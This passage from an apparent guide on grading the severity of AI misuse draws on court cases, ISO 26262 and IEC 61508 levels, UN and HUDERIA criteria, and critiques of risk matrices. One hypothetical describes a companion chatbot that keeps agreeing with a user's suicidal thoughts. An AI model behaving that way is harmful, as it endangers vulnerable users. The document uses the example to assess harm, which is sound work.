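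Most serious misuse falls under several of these notions, and the label a company chooses can determine which of its teams handles the case. EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses a judgment about the online marketplace Russmedia, where an unidentified user posted an advertisement with a woman's photographs and phone number, falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The court dealt with the case under data protection law. A company following this example might send a similar complaint to its privacy team, and its safety team might never consider how the advertisement could harm the woman.

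### Sexual images fabricated of a real person

The closest court findings concern real images. In *M.Ș.D. v. Romania* (December 2024), a woman's former partner had shared intimate photographs of her online in revenge, and strangers then harassed her for sexual services. The European Court of Human Rights relied on psychological evaluations, which confirmed serious and long-term effects, including on her ability to form and maintain relationships. It held that being able to sue him was no substitute for adequate criminal law.

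Much of the injury in the Romanian case came from humiliation and from the way strangers behaved, and a convincing fabricated image can cause both. The court also counts malicious impersonation among the forms of online violence that can undermine psychological integrity. The loss of privacy is different, though, because a fabricated image reveals nothing about the victim's body.

A fake nude violates a person's integrity if they didn't consent to it. Techdirt's *nudification* page criticises a Minnesota law against nudification tools, partly because the law applies even when the person consented. An adult who makes a fake nude of themselves and keeps it private violates nobody's integrity, so an assessor shouldn't count every sexual image a system produces as a harm.

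The offender's motive is a poor guide to how severe the harm is. According to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026), the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake laws avoided prison after the judge found "no malicious motive". His motive may be relevant to the punishment, but the harm to the girl doesn't depend on it.

Repair is usually incomplete. Russmedia removed the false advertisement within an hour of learning about it, but others had already shared it. Therapy may help with the psychological injury, but copies of an image can resurface years later.

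The image and the lack of consent are enough to show a violation, but showing lasting psychological injury requires assessing the victim. The number of images can exceed the number of victims. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports a lawsuit alleging hundreds of images of at least 59 girls. Complaints probably understate both numbers, because coming forward can expose victims to further harm. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a US judge found women suing over sexual deepfakes reasonably feared harm and retaliation if they had to reveal their names.

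### A companion chatbot that deepens suicidal thinking

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts every night, and it keeps agreeing that life isn't worth living. If the user dies or is hurt in an attempt, this counts as harm under both readings. If the user's suicidal thinking gets worse but they don't physically hurt themselves, a lasting deterioration counts under the broad reading as an injury to the mind. Under the narrow reading, it counts only if the assessor accepts that damage to health includes mental illness.

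A company using ALTAI could easily misclassify this case by recording the user's dependence on the chatbot only as a problem of autonomy, without considering that it might end in death. Suicidal thinking often passes or responds to treatment, but death is irreversible, so the assessor has to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the usual one.

Causation is the hardest thing to show. Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, but not what the user would have thought without it. Comparing users with the general population doesn't settle this, because people already in distress may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. If 3% of users have serious suicidal thoughts, compared with 1% of other people (invented figures), the chatbot may have caused the difference or attracted people who already had such thoughts.

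A better test would randomly assign users to the current chatbot or to a version with a new safeguard, and give everyone the same clinical questionnaire at the start and three months later. Suppose that at the end, 360 of 10,000 users of the current version have serious suicidal thoughts, compared with 260 of 10,000 users with the safeguard. If the groups were alike at the start and the difference is too large to be chance, the missing safeguard accounts for about 100 cases. The trial would need a way to get help to anyone in danger in either group.

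Harm to integrity happens to individuals, so a benefit to some people doesn't undo an injury to others. If a chatbot relieves suicidal thinking in 150 people and worsens it in 50, it has still harmed those 50, even though a measure of total well-being would probably count the result as a success.

### Exploitation of a child

The narrow reading covers physical abuse but not an adult's use of a chatbot to write messages that pressure a child into sending sexual images. Under the broad reading, this is coercion and a violation of the child, even if the two never meet. Belgium's constitution, for example, gives every child a right to respect for their "moral, physical, mental and sexual integrity".

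An assessor shouldn't wait for evidence of psychological injury here, because the messages and images are enough to show the violation. A child may not recognise the abuse or may be too frightened to report it, and symptoms can take years to appear. Support can help the child recover, but nobody can guarantee that every copy of an image will be deleted.

AI-generated abuse images may harm real people. *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman whose abuser filmed her as a small child and distributed the recordings. She alleges that the recordings ended up in the training data for xAI's model Grok, and that Grok now produces new images of her abuse. If she is right, each new image violates her again, and deleting the original files wouldn't necessarily remove what the model learned from them.

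Jankowicz contrasts her case with an August 2026 ruling by a US appeals court. The court held that the constitution protects privately possessing AI-made abuse images at home if they depict no real person. Jankowicz objects that the ruling seems to ignore the harm that generative AI perpetuates.

An abuse image of an invented child doesn't violate the integrity of the child it shows, because that child doesn't exist, but real children may have been harmed when the training data was made, and an offender may use the image to persuade a real child that abuse is normal. An assessor therefore has to consider how the image was made and how it may be used before concluding that it has no victim. The company may also have other good reasons to treat such images as extremely serious.

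### Distress from a wrongful accusation

The agency with the face-matching tool expected 200 false matches in 10,000 searches. In most cases, staff might notice the mistake before anyone contacts the person. In others, the police might question the person in front of their neighbours, or an employer might hear about the match and dismiss them. This harms the person's reputation first, and sometimes their livelihood and mental health.

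The narrow reading counts distress or stigma only if it damages the person's health. On the broad reading, brief distress alone isn't enough, but lasting stigma can be. In a Turkish case, a man lost his job over alleged links to a terrorist organisation. The European Court of Human Rights found the consequences serious enough to fall under Article 8, partly because the stigma made it very difficult for him to find other work. In a Greek case, the court found that even statements in private documents, known to only a few people, were serious enough to harm a woman's professional and social life.

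Discrimination can also make a short encounter more serious. The court applies Article 8 to an identity check if the person has an arguable claim that officers singled them out because of physical or ethnic characteristics. The court was considering the officers' reasons, so this doesn't settle whether a higher error rate for one ethnic group has the same legal effect. Even so, the agency should record whether the same people or groups keep getting false matches, because a fifth stop may be much more humiliating than the first.

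This is usually the easiest of the four harms to repair. The agency can withdraw the accusation, correct its records, notify everyone it told and pay compensation. But the harm can continue after someone's name is cleared. A 2025 case in the court's Article 8 updates concerned police who disclosed a person's rape charge during an employment check, even though the person had been acquitted.

The agency has to follow up its false matches to find out how serious the consequences are. Its own records can show what staff did and whom they told, while employment and medical records, used with the person's permission, can show what happened next. The tool's error rate can't show this, because the same kind of error may delay one person by ten minutes and cause another to lose their job.

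## Severity scales and criticality levels

Once assessors know which harms count, they still need a way to grade them. ALTAI makes this harder because it has assessors assign criticality levels to consequences. Consequences are graded by severity, while criticality levels apply to parts of the system, such as the software that steers a car.

A company needs both a severity scale and criticality levels. Engineers can't tell from a severity, such as "someone could die", how much testing is enough. A criticality level, such as "level B" for steering software, sets that amount, but they can't tell from it whether a failure would bruise people or kill them.

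### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems such as railway signals and emergency shut-down systems in chemical plants. The IEC's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) describes four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a target for how much a safety function must reduce risk. A safety function is a specific protective task, such as opening a valve within two seconds when tank pressure gets too high.

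| Level | Factor by which the safety function must reduce risk |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

To choose a level, engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function and decide what frequency is tolerable. In the IEC's example, an accident that kills one person would happen about once in 10 years without the function. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers that to about once in 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less deadly.

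The required level also depends on what other protection exists. If the company could tolerate only one such accident in 5,000 years, it would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which means SIL 2. But if a fence already prevented nine in ten of these accidents, the safety function would need to reduce the remaining risk by a factor of only 50, and SIL 1 would be enough.

Severity still influences the choice, because people tolerate deaths less often than bruises. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* describes one common method, the risk graph. Engineers follow its branches according to how severe the consequence would be, how often people are in danger, whether they can avoid it, and how probable the event is.

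A level has to govern how people write and check software as well as how often parts may break. Engineers can measure how fast valves wear out, but software errors are there from the start. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 65% of the primary causes arose before the system went into service. Mistakes in the specification alone accounted for 44%.

This is awkward for machine learning, where much of a system's behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written code. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* that code reviews and tests of whether every line of code has run are poorly suited to such systems. Engineers can assign a strict level to a neural network, but some of the usual ways of meeting it don't work.

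### A steering assistant at motorway speed

Car makers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508. Its levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and engineers assign them based on three factors. Severity is the extent of the injuries. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm.

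| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
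| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The severity classes already contain a probability. One way to assign them uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors rate injuries up to 6. A crash is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing injuries rated 5 or 6, and S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing injuries rated 3 or higher. A crash with a 9% chance of a 5 or 6 and a 5% chance of a 3 or 4 is therefore S2, even though about one in eleven such crashes would cause injuries the victim might not survive.

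Engineers then look up the level in this table from the standard's first edition. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, reproduces the table. QM (quality management) means that a car maker's ordinary quality controls are enough.

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
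| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

Becker and colleagues classify this failure of a system that keeps a car in its lane:

1. The situation: the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, with no pedestrians around. The driver is supposed to watch the road but isn't doing so.
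2. The failure: the system steers too little, and the car leaves its lane.
3. Severity: the car hits a rigid obstacle beside the road, which can kill the people inside. This is S3.
4. Exposure: cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation. This is E4.
5. Controllability: an inattentive driver can hardly prevent the crash. This is C3.
6. The level: S3, E4 and C3 give D.

The same hazard gets a B if the driver is paying attention. The crash would be just as severe, so the difference comes entirely from controllability. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers needed around ten seconds to refocus on the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in ten seconds.

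The researchers treat driver inattention as foreseeable misuse. Their result shows how assessing misuse can change a criticality level. A company that assumed every driver obeyed the manual would stop at B and hold the steering software to weaker requirements.

Becker and colleagues repeated this for 48 driving situations and gave each hazard the strictest level they found. Steering too hard received level D even with an attentive driver, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves less time to react than a slow drift. Controllability can also reverse an intuitive ranking. Borg and colleagues found that the main hazard of a pedestrian braking system was unnecessary braking, since a driver can still brake if the system misses someone.

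You can also find the grade in the table by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Adding ordinal grades is normally a mistake. It works here only because the table always gives one step of severity the same weight as one step of exposure or controllability, and that equivalence is a value judgement. Such judgements are explicit in ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts".

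The table also shows why a company should report the severity alongside the level. In a common situation (E4), light injuries that nobody can prevent (S1, C3) get a B, and so do fatal injuries that a driver can easily prevent (S3, C1).

### When someone causes the failure on purpose

Exposure measures how often a random failure would coincide with a dangerous situation, and controllability measures how often a surprised driver would still get out of it. Both depend on failures happening at random, so neither is very useful if an attacker can choose when the failure happens.

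Suppose a steering fault is dangerous only on an icy bridge, which most cars rarely cross, and drivers can normally correct the fault. S3, E1 and C2 give QM, so the car maker needs no special precautions. If an attacker can trigger the fault remotely, the realistic classes are E4 and C3, and the level rises from QM to D even though the car is the same.

An assessor could set exposure and controllability to their highest class for every deliberate act. S1 would then always give B, S2 C and S3 D, so the level would depend on severity alone. This is a sensible worst case, but it ignores how hard the attack is. An S3 attack that takes a team of specialists a year would get the same D as one that takes a teenager an afternoon. Replacing exposure with a rating of attack feasibility distinguishes the two.

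A hazard can remain controllable during an attack. For example, if the steering motor is too weak to overpower the driver, an alert driver can resist it whether a fault or an attacker is turning the wheel. The assessor has to check whether controllability depends on a physical limit like this one or on good timing, because an attacker can spoil the timing but can't remove the physical limit through software.

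Safety integrity levels have a similar weakness. Suppose a chatbot's filter stops 79 of every 80 requests for help with a crime, a risk reduction of 80. For a single request that sounds good. But if each attempt has an independent 1-in-80 chance of getting through, someone who tries 80 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (79/80)^80 ≈ 0.63

The UK's Health and Safety Executive distinguishes safety systems that have to act no more than once a year from those that act more often. Engineers express the reliability of the first kind as the probability that the system fails each time it is needed, and the reliability of the second kind as failures per hour. A chatbot's filter is of the second kind, so its failure rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts.

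The standards' levels were not designed to account for attackers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next one. The draft of that edition requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they analyse hazards, but the requirements for dealing with it are in separate security standards, as Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* explains.

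Much malicious use of a car falls outside the ASIL table. If someone uses a car's location feature to stalk a partner, the car works perfectly and nobody crashes. ISO 26262 classes damage that isn't safety-related as S0, which has no row in the table. SAE's engineering guidance, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), covers only hazards that can lead to a collision.

### Scale, scope and remedy

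Human rights specialists grade severity by what happens to people, whatever the cause. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. According to the commentary on Principle 14, companies should judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), a guide to the principles, explains the three criteria. Scale is how grave the impact is. Scope is how many people it affects or will affect. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the impact.

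Money counts as a remedy only if it can bring about such a restoration. If a benefits agency's software wrongly stops someone's payments for a week, paying the missing amount with interest may put things right. If the same error stops the payments for six months and the person loses their home, a later payment may not restore the home, the contact with neighbours or the children's school places. This second harm is graver and much harder to remedy.

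The UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* counts an impact as severe if it meets one or more of the three criteria. A grave injury to a single person can therefore be severe. If a company multiplied the scores for the three criteria instead, the same injury might not count as severe, because the low number of people affected would reduce the total.

None of the criteria depends on how often a dangerous situation arises or whether the victim could have reacted in time. An assessor can therefore apply them to both accidents and malicious use. The UN also separates risks to people from risks to the company, so a lawsuit or bad publicity doesn't make an impact more severe.

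The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, applies these criteria to AI in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). This is voluntary guidance for companies and public bodies on assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal.

Under HUDERIA's four elements, an organisation analyses the context, consults, where appropriate, the people who might be affected, assesses the impacts and plans how to reduce them. It considers scale, scope and reversibility twice, first in rough form at the start and then in more detail during the impact assessment. It treats probability as a separate variable.

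The Council of Europe defines the criteria a little more broadly than the UN does. Its scope criterion includes how long the impact lasts as well as how many people it affects. Assessors judging reversibility consider how much effort recovery would take, which can differ between people. An employee with savings may recover from a wrongful dismissal in a few months, while a colleague whose residence permit depends on the job may have to leave the country.

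Assessors should also look at how an impact is distributed. Suppose a city's software wrongly rejects 300 of 100,000 benefit claims, or 0.3%. If all 300 came from a group of 1,000 disabled claimants, the rate in that group is 30%. The Council of Europe calls this share the group's "level of exposure". Readers who know ISO 26262 may misread the term, because in that car safety standard "exposure" concerns the driving situation.

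The Council of Europe's HUDERIA lets authorities and project teams decide whether to combine the variables with a formula, a matrix or a set of rules. It has no equivalent of S3 or level D, and suggests only that the method may take into account both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. This flexibility makes HUDERIA usable for almost any system, but two teams can follow it faithfully and give the same harm different grades.

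### Grading incidents after the fact

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades harm already reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The tracker grades each incident in every category on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

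Ten of the categories come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database shows that CSET's annotators recorded a level of tangible harm and answered separate questions, such as whether an incident had violated human rights or involved a minor. The MIT team added measurable criteria for the five grades and later added three more categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can find out), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Before that, an incident in which a chatbot drove someone into depression had no obvious category.

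A language model assigns all the grades, because the database is too large for people to review by hand. The model reads the reports about an incident along with written criteria and picks a grade for each type of harm. The MIT team tested this method in a small pilot, described in MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of grades. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint set of grades, and the team compared the grades from eight language models with that set.

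The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which takes into account how far apart two grades are. A gap of one grade counts as 1, a gap of two as 4 and a gap of three as 9. The researchers add up these penalties and compare the total with what they would expect if the reviewers' grades were matched by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, so they disagreed 69% as much as they would have by chance. This counts as only "fair" by a common convention. They had the same reports and instructions, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in grading severity from incomplete reports, not in a lack of expertise.

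Several models agreed with the joint answer better than the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reviewers' 0.31 measures agreement between the two reviewers before they had talked, while the models were scored against an answer that two people had discussed and corrected. A fairer test would compare the models with a third person who graded the incidents alone.

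A model with high agreement can still be inconsistent between runs. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly beat the reviewers' score on severity, but it was the least consistent across all the tracker's classifications when the team ran it three times on the same incident. It gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. The pilot covered only ten types of harm, so it can't show how reliable the grades are in all 13 categories.

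The tracker shows how many incidents have each grade in interactive charts, and a few patterns stand out in the team's summaries:

- In an earlier version with about 1,600 incidents, only one had a grade above negligible for environmental damage, according to MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity*.
- The number of incidents with moderate or high grades in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, as MIT AI Incident Tracker's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports.
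- The share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident Timeline*.

These figures describe what people report, and reporting is voluntary. Environmental damage is nearly absent, probably because nobody files an incident report when a data centre uses more electricity. In each harm category, "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. A fatal car crash can therefore count as negligible in a dozen categories, so a chart of mostly negligible grades wouldn't mean that most incidents are harmless.

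### Comparing injuries to body and mind

The tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest grade in any category. Sorting this way is convenient, but it treats a severe financial loss, a severe injury and severe psychological harm as equally bad. The grades do not support this, because each category has its own criteria.

The most ambitious solution is to measure harms in a common unit. Health economists often use years of healthy life, reducing each year by the share of health that an illness takes away. With invented weights, someone who loses 40% of their health to depression for two years loses 0.8 healthy years, and someone who loses 20% to a broken leg for six months loses 0.1. The depression is therefore eight times as bad on this measure.

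The weights are open to dispute, though, because they usually come from surveys, and healthy people often rate a disability as worse than people who live with it do. A health measure also leaves out violations of someone's integrity that cause no symptoms, such as a fake nude that the victim never finds out about.

Assessors can avoid needing a common unit by choosing a criticality level for each kind of harm separately and then adopting the strictest. Engineers in the process industry face a version of this problem when a single failure can injure people, pollute a river and destroy equipment. IEC (2016) has separate guidance for environmental damage, for loss of property and for failures that cause more than one type of loss. This approach removes the need to add different kinds of harm together, but assessors still have to decide which psychological injuries should be treated as strictly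 as a broken leg.

A company can at least make that decision visible by giving examples for each grade. Here, the lawnmower's four-grade scale has a second column for psychological harm:

| Grade | Bodily harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A graze | An upsetting evening |
| 2 | A cut that needs stitches | Several weeks of poor sleep and anxiety |
| 3 | A lost toe | A depression that keeps someone off work for a year |
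| 4 | Death | Trauma that leaves someone unable to live independently |

Many people would object to the last row because they think nothing is as bad as death. Others might say that a year of depression is far worse than losing a toe. These objections are useful, and nobody could raise them if the company had published only the word "severe".

### One death and many small injuries

Severity ratings in ISO 26262 largely do not depend on how many people are harmed. A crash that kills one person and a crash that kills five are both rated S3. This is tolerable for a single car, which holds only a few people, but a fault in software that millions of people use can hurt thousands on the same day.

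Adding up the harm takes the number of people affected into account, but some people find the results unacceptable. Suppose one failure kills a person who would have lived another 40 years, or 14,600 days, and another gives 20,000 people a headache that ruins one day each. If a ruined day counts as a lost one, the headaches are worse by 5,400 days. Many people would still prevent the death first, because no headache sufferer's complaint compares with that of the person who dies.

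A rule that no number of small harms can outweigh a death is harder to defend for small risks spread over a large population than for a choice between saving a known victim and preventing many headaches. People drive to the cinema, although each trip carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Taken strictly, the rule would forbid any convenience that leads to even one extra death among millions of users.

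Assessors can leave this dispute unsettled and report how many people would suffer harm at each grade, for example "one person at grade 4 and none below" or "20,000 people at grade 1". A regulator who adds up harms and one who puts deaths first can both use those figures.

### Harm that no single incident shows

Some harms are too small or too spread out to appear in any one case. The MIT team acknowledges that its tracker misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. In a 2026 report on AI, the UN human rights office asked companies and governments to look for collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones, according to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

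Suppose a program that ranks job applications slightly underrates women. If 50,000 men and 50,000 equally qualified women apply, and the program recommends 12% of the men and 10% of the women for an interview, 1,000 women miss out. No rejected woman can tell whether she is one of them, because 88% of the men were rejected too. There is nothing to report to an incident database, and a reviewer looking at any one application might find the decision reasonable.

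Under HUDERIA, assessors ask whether an impact grows when other organisations use similar systems. If only one employer uses a hiring program that is slightly biased against women, a woman can apply elsewhere. But if most employers in her field use it, she meets the same bias each time she applies, and a slight disadvantage can become a lasting one. Each employer would still see only the small gap in its own hiring and might grade it as minor.

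Evidence of such harm comes from comparing groups rather than grading individual cases. An employer with 200 applicants, half of them women, would expect a difference of only two recommendations, which it couldn't distinguish from chance. The program's provider can find the harm much more easily by pooling results from all its customers, if they agree to share them.

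## Combining likelihood and severity into one rating

A company that has estimated how likely each kind of misuse is, and graded how badly each could hurt people, still has to decide which to deal with first. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell holds a rating, usually with a traffic-light colour. Here is one for misuse that could injure people in the coming year, with invented bands:

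| | Low severity (under 10 injured) | Medium severity (10–99 injured) | High severity (100 or more injured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood (above 50%) | Medium | High | High |
| Medium likelihood (10–50%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Low likelihood (under 10%) | Low | Low | Medium |

The assessor picks a row and a column in the risk matrix and reads off the rating. This takes minutes, and a board can see thirty risks on one page. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, list the World Health Organization among the users of matrices. They also quote Britain's National Health Service, which wants a matrix to be simple, give consistent results whoever fills it in, and cover clinical, financial and reputational risks. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, says the discussion they prompt is sometimes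 more useful than the rating.

### Two scenarios in the wrong order

Suppose scenario A has a 49% chance of injuring 90 people, and scenario B has a 51% chance of injuring 10. The matrix rates A medium and B high. But the expected number of injuries is 0.49 × 90 = 44.1 for A and 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 for B. A company that follows the matrix deals with B first, even though B's expected harm is less than an eighth of A's.

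The two-percentage-point difference in likelihood affects the rating because it crosses a boundary, while the ninefold difference in injuries has no effect because both numbers fall in the same band. If the company had put the likelihood boundary at 55%, the same two scenarios would both rate medium. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the oil industry magazine JPT of research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, makes the more general point that a small change in the bands can change the ranking a lot, and that there is no scientific method for choosing the bands.

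Rankings can also depend on how someone divides up the harm. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the second leak ranks higher because each spill is more severe. But the first leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week. A company that rates every fraudulent message separately could make the same mistake, since each message looks trivial even if the whole campaign ruins hundreds of people.

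### Cox's criticism

Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that rating errors follow from the matrix format itself. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks can get the same rating. Cox also objected that severity has no objective grade when the consequences are uncertain, so two users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Ratings are also a poor basis for deciding how to spend money. A "high" risk that costs $10 million to reduce slightly may deserve less attention than a "medium" one that costs $10,000 to remove.

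The harshest finding concerns hazards that are less likely the more severe they are. Put both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, call anything above 0.5 high, and suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

| Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |

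Every "medium" risk on this line is smaller than every "low" one. A coin toss would rank them better, and Cox called risk matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI misuse often follows roughly this pattern, because petty scams are common and mass-casualty attacks are very rare.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on twelve infections that can spread through donated blood in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's worst case requires, but every infection that the matrix rated higher also had a higher calculated risk. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only when the researchers added four artificial data points derived from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem is real but limited, and advised people to keep using matrices as one input to a decision.

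The agreement between the matrix and the calculation is only mildly reassuring. The severity numbers came from the same judgements as the severity grades, so some agreement was inevitable. The "low" category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

Cox also worked out what a matrix would have to look like to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions:

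- Every risk in the top category is greater than every risk in the bottom one.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity can't move a risk from the bottom category to the top without passing through the middle.
- Risks of equal size get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories.

Only one three-by-three design with three ratings meets all these conditions. Every cell in the bottom row and left column is low, the top right cell is high, and the other three cells are medium. Scenarios A and B are both medium in this design, so the matrix no longer misranks them, but it doesn't distinguish between them either.

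A matrix that is consistent about expected harm rates anything in the lowest likelihood band as low, however many people it could kill, because that band includes probabilities close to zero, and a large number multiplied by almost zero is still small. The matrix therefore can't distinguish rare catastrophes from minor risks unless someone divides the lowest band much more finely.

### Defences and repairs

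Julian Talbot agrees with most of the critics' findings but thinks the critics have studied poorly defined matrices without the information that normally goes with them. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug. His point is fair for workshops where experienced people argue over each rating. But scenarios A and B had exact bands and inputs, and the matrix still ranked them in the wrong order.

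The claim that matrices make ratings consistent has less support. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazards of public leisure activities, even after lengthy reflection. They traced the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which better instructions may not change. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk.

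A matrix may not be the clearest way to present a risk. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which a matrix wasn't always better than a short text. Colour can also mislead. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, a risk communication group at Cambridge, reports that people preferred to reduce a risk when doing so would change its colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A company could therefore spend its money on moving a risk from just inside red to just inside yellow.

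*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) redesigns the matrix for weather warnings to fix some of its faults. In the paper's example of one such fault, one forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme weather a 9% chance each, while another gives moderate weather an 11% chance and rules out anything worse. If a warning requires a 10% chance in at least one category, only the milder forecast triggers one.

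Their solution is to make the severity classes overlap. Forecasters estimate the chance of "moderate or worse", then "severe or worse", then "extreme", and issue the highest warning that any of these produces. The first forecast now gives a 27% chance of "moderate or worse", which is enough to trigger a warning.

Someone assessing misuse can do the same by asking how likely it is that at least 10 people get hurt, then at least 100, then at least 1,000. That is better than picking one severity for a misuse that could turn out in many ways. It doesn't fix the problem with scenario A, though, because the chance of at least 10 injuries is still 49% against 51%. Only another boundary between 10 and 90 injuries would separate the two scenarios.

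### Bands that span orders of magnitude

AI researchers also grade severity on short scales. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 experts used five grades from negligible to catastrophic. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) kept the matrix but made its bands far wider. They adapted a method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, which traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each link. For AI, they ask assessors for rough bands because nobody has the data to calculate exact probabilities for unprecedented events.

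| Severity level | Label | Deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 |
| 3 | Severe | 700 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million |

Other rows define the same levels by damage in dollars, lost jobs, environmental damage and social disruption. No row covers psychological harm or nonfatal injuries, so an assessor rating the harm from widespread fake nudes has to express it in dollars or describe it as social disruption.

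Likelihood levels 8 down to 1 each cover a factor of ten, from "1 in 10 or more" to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million". Level 0 is for things that are practically impossible. To find the level for a misuse, the assessor can multiply three probabilities: that the system has the dangerous capability, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. With invented figures:

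0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

A table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a harm at likelihood level 6 that would cause about 1,000 deaths, which is severity level 3, has a risk level of 5.

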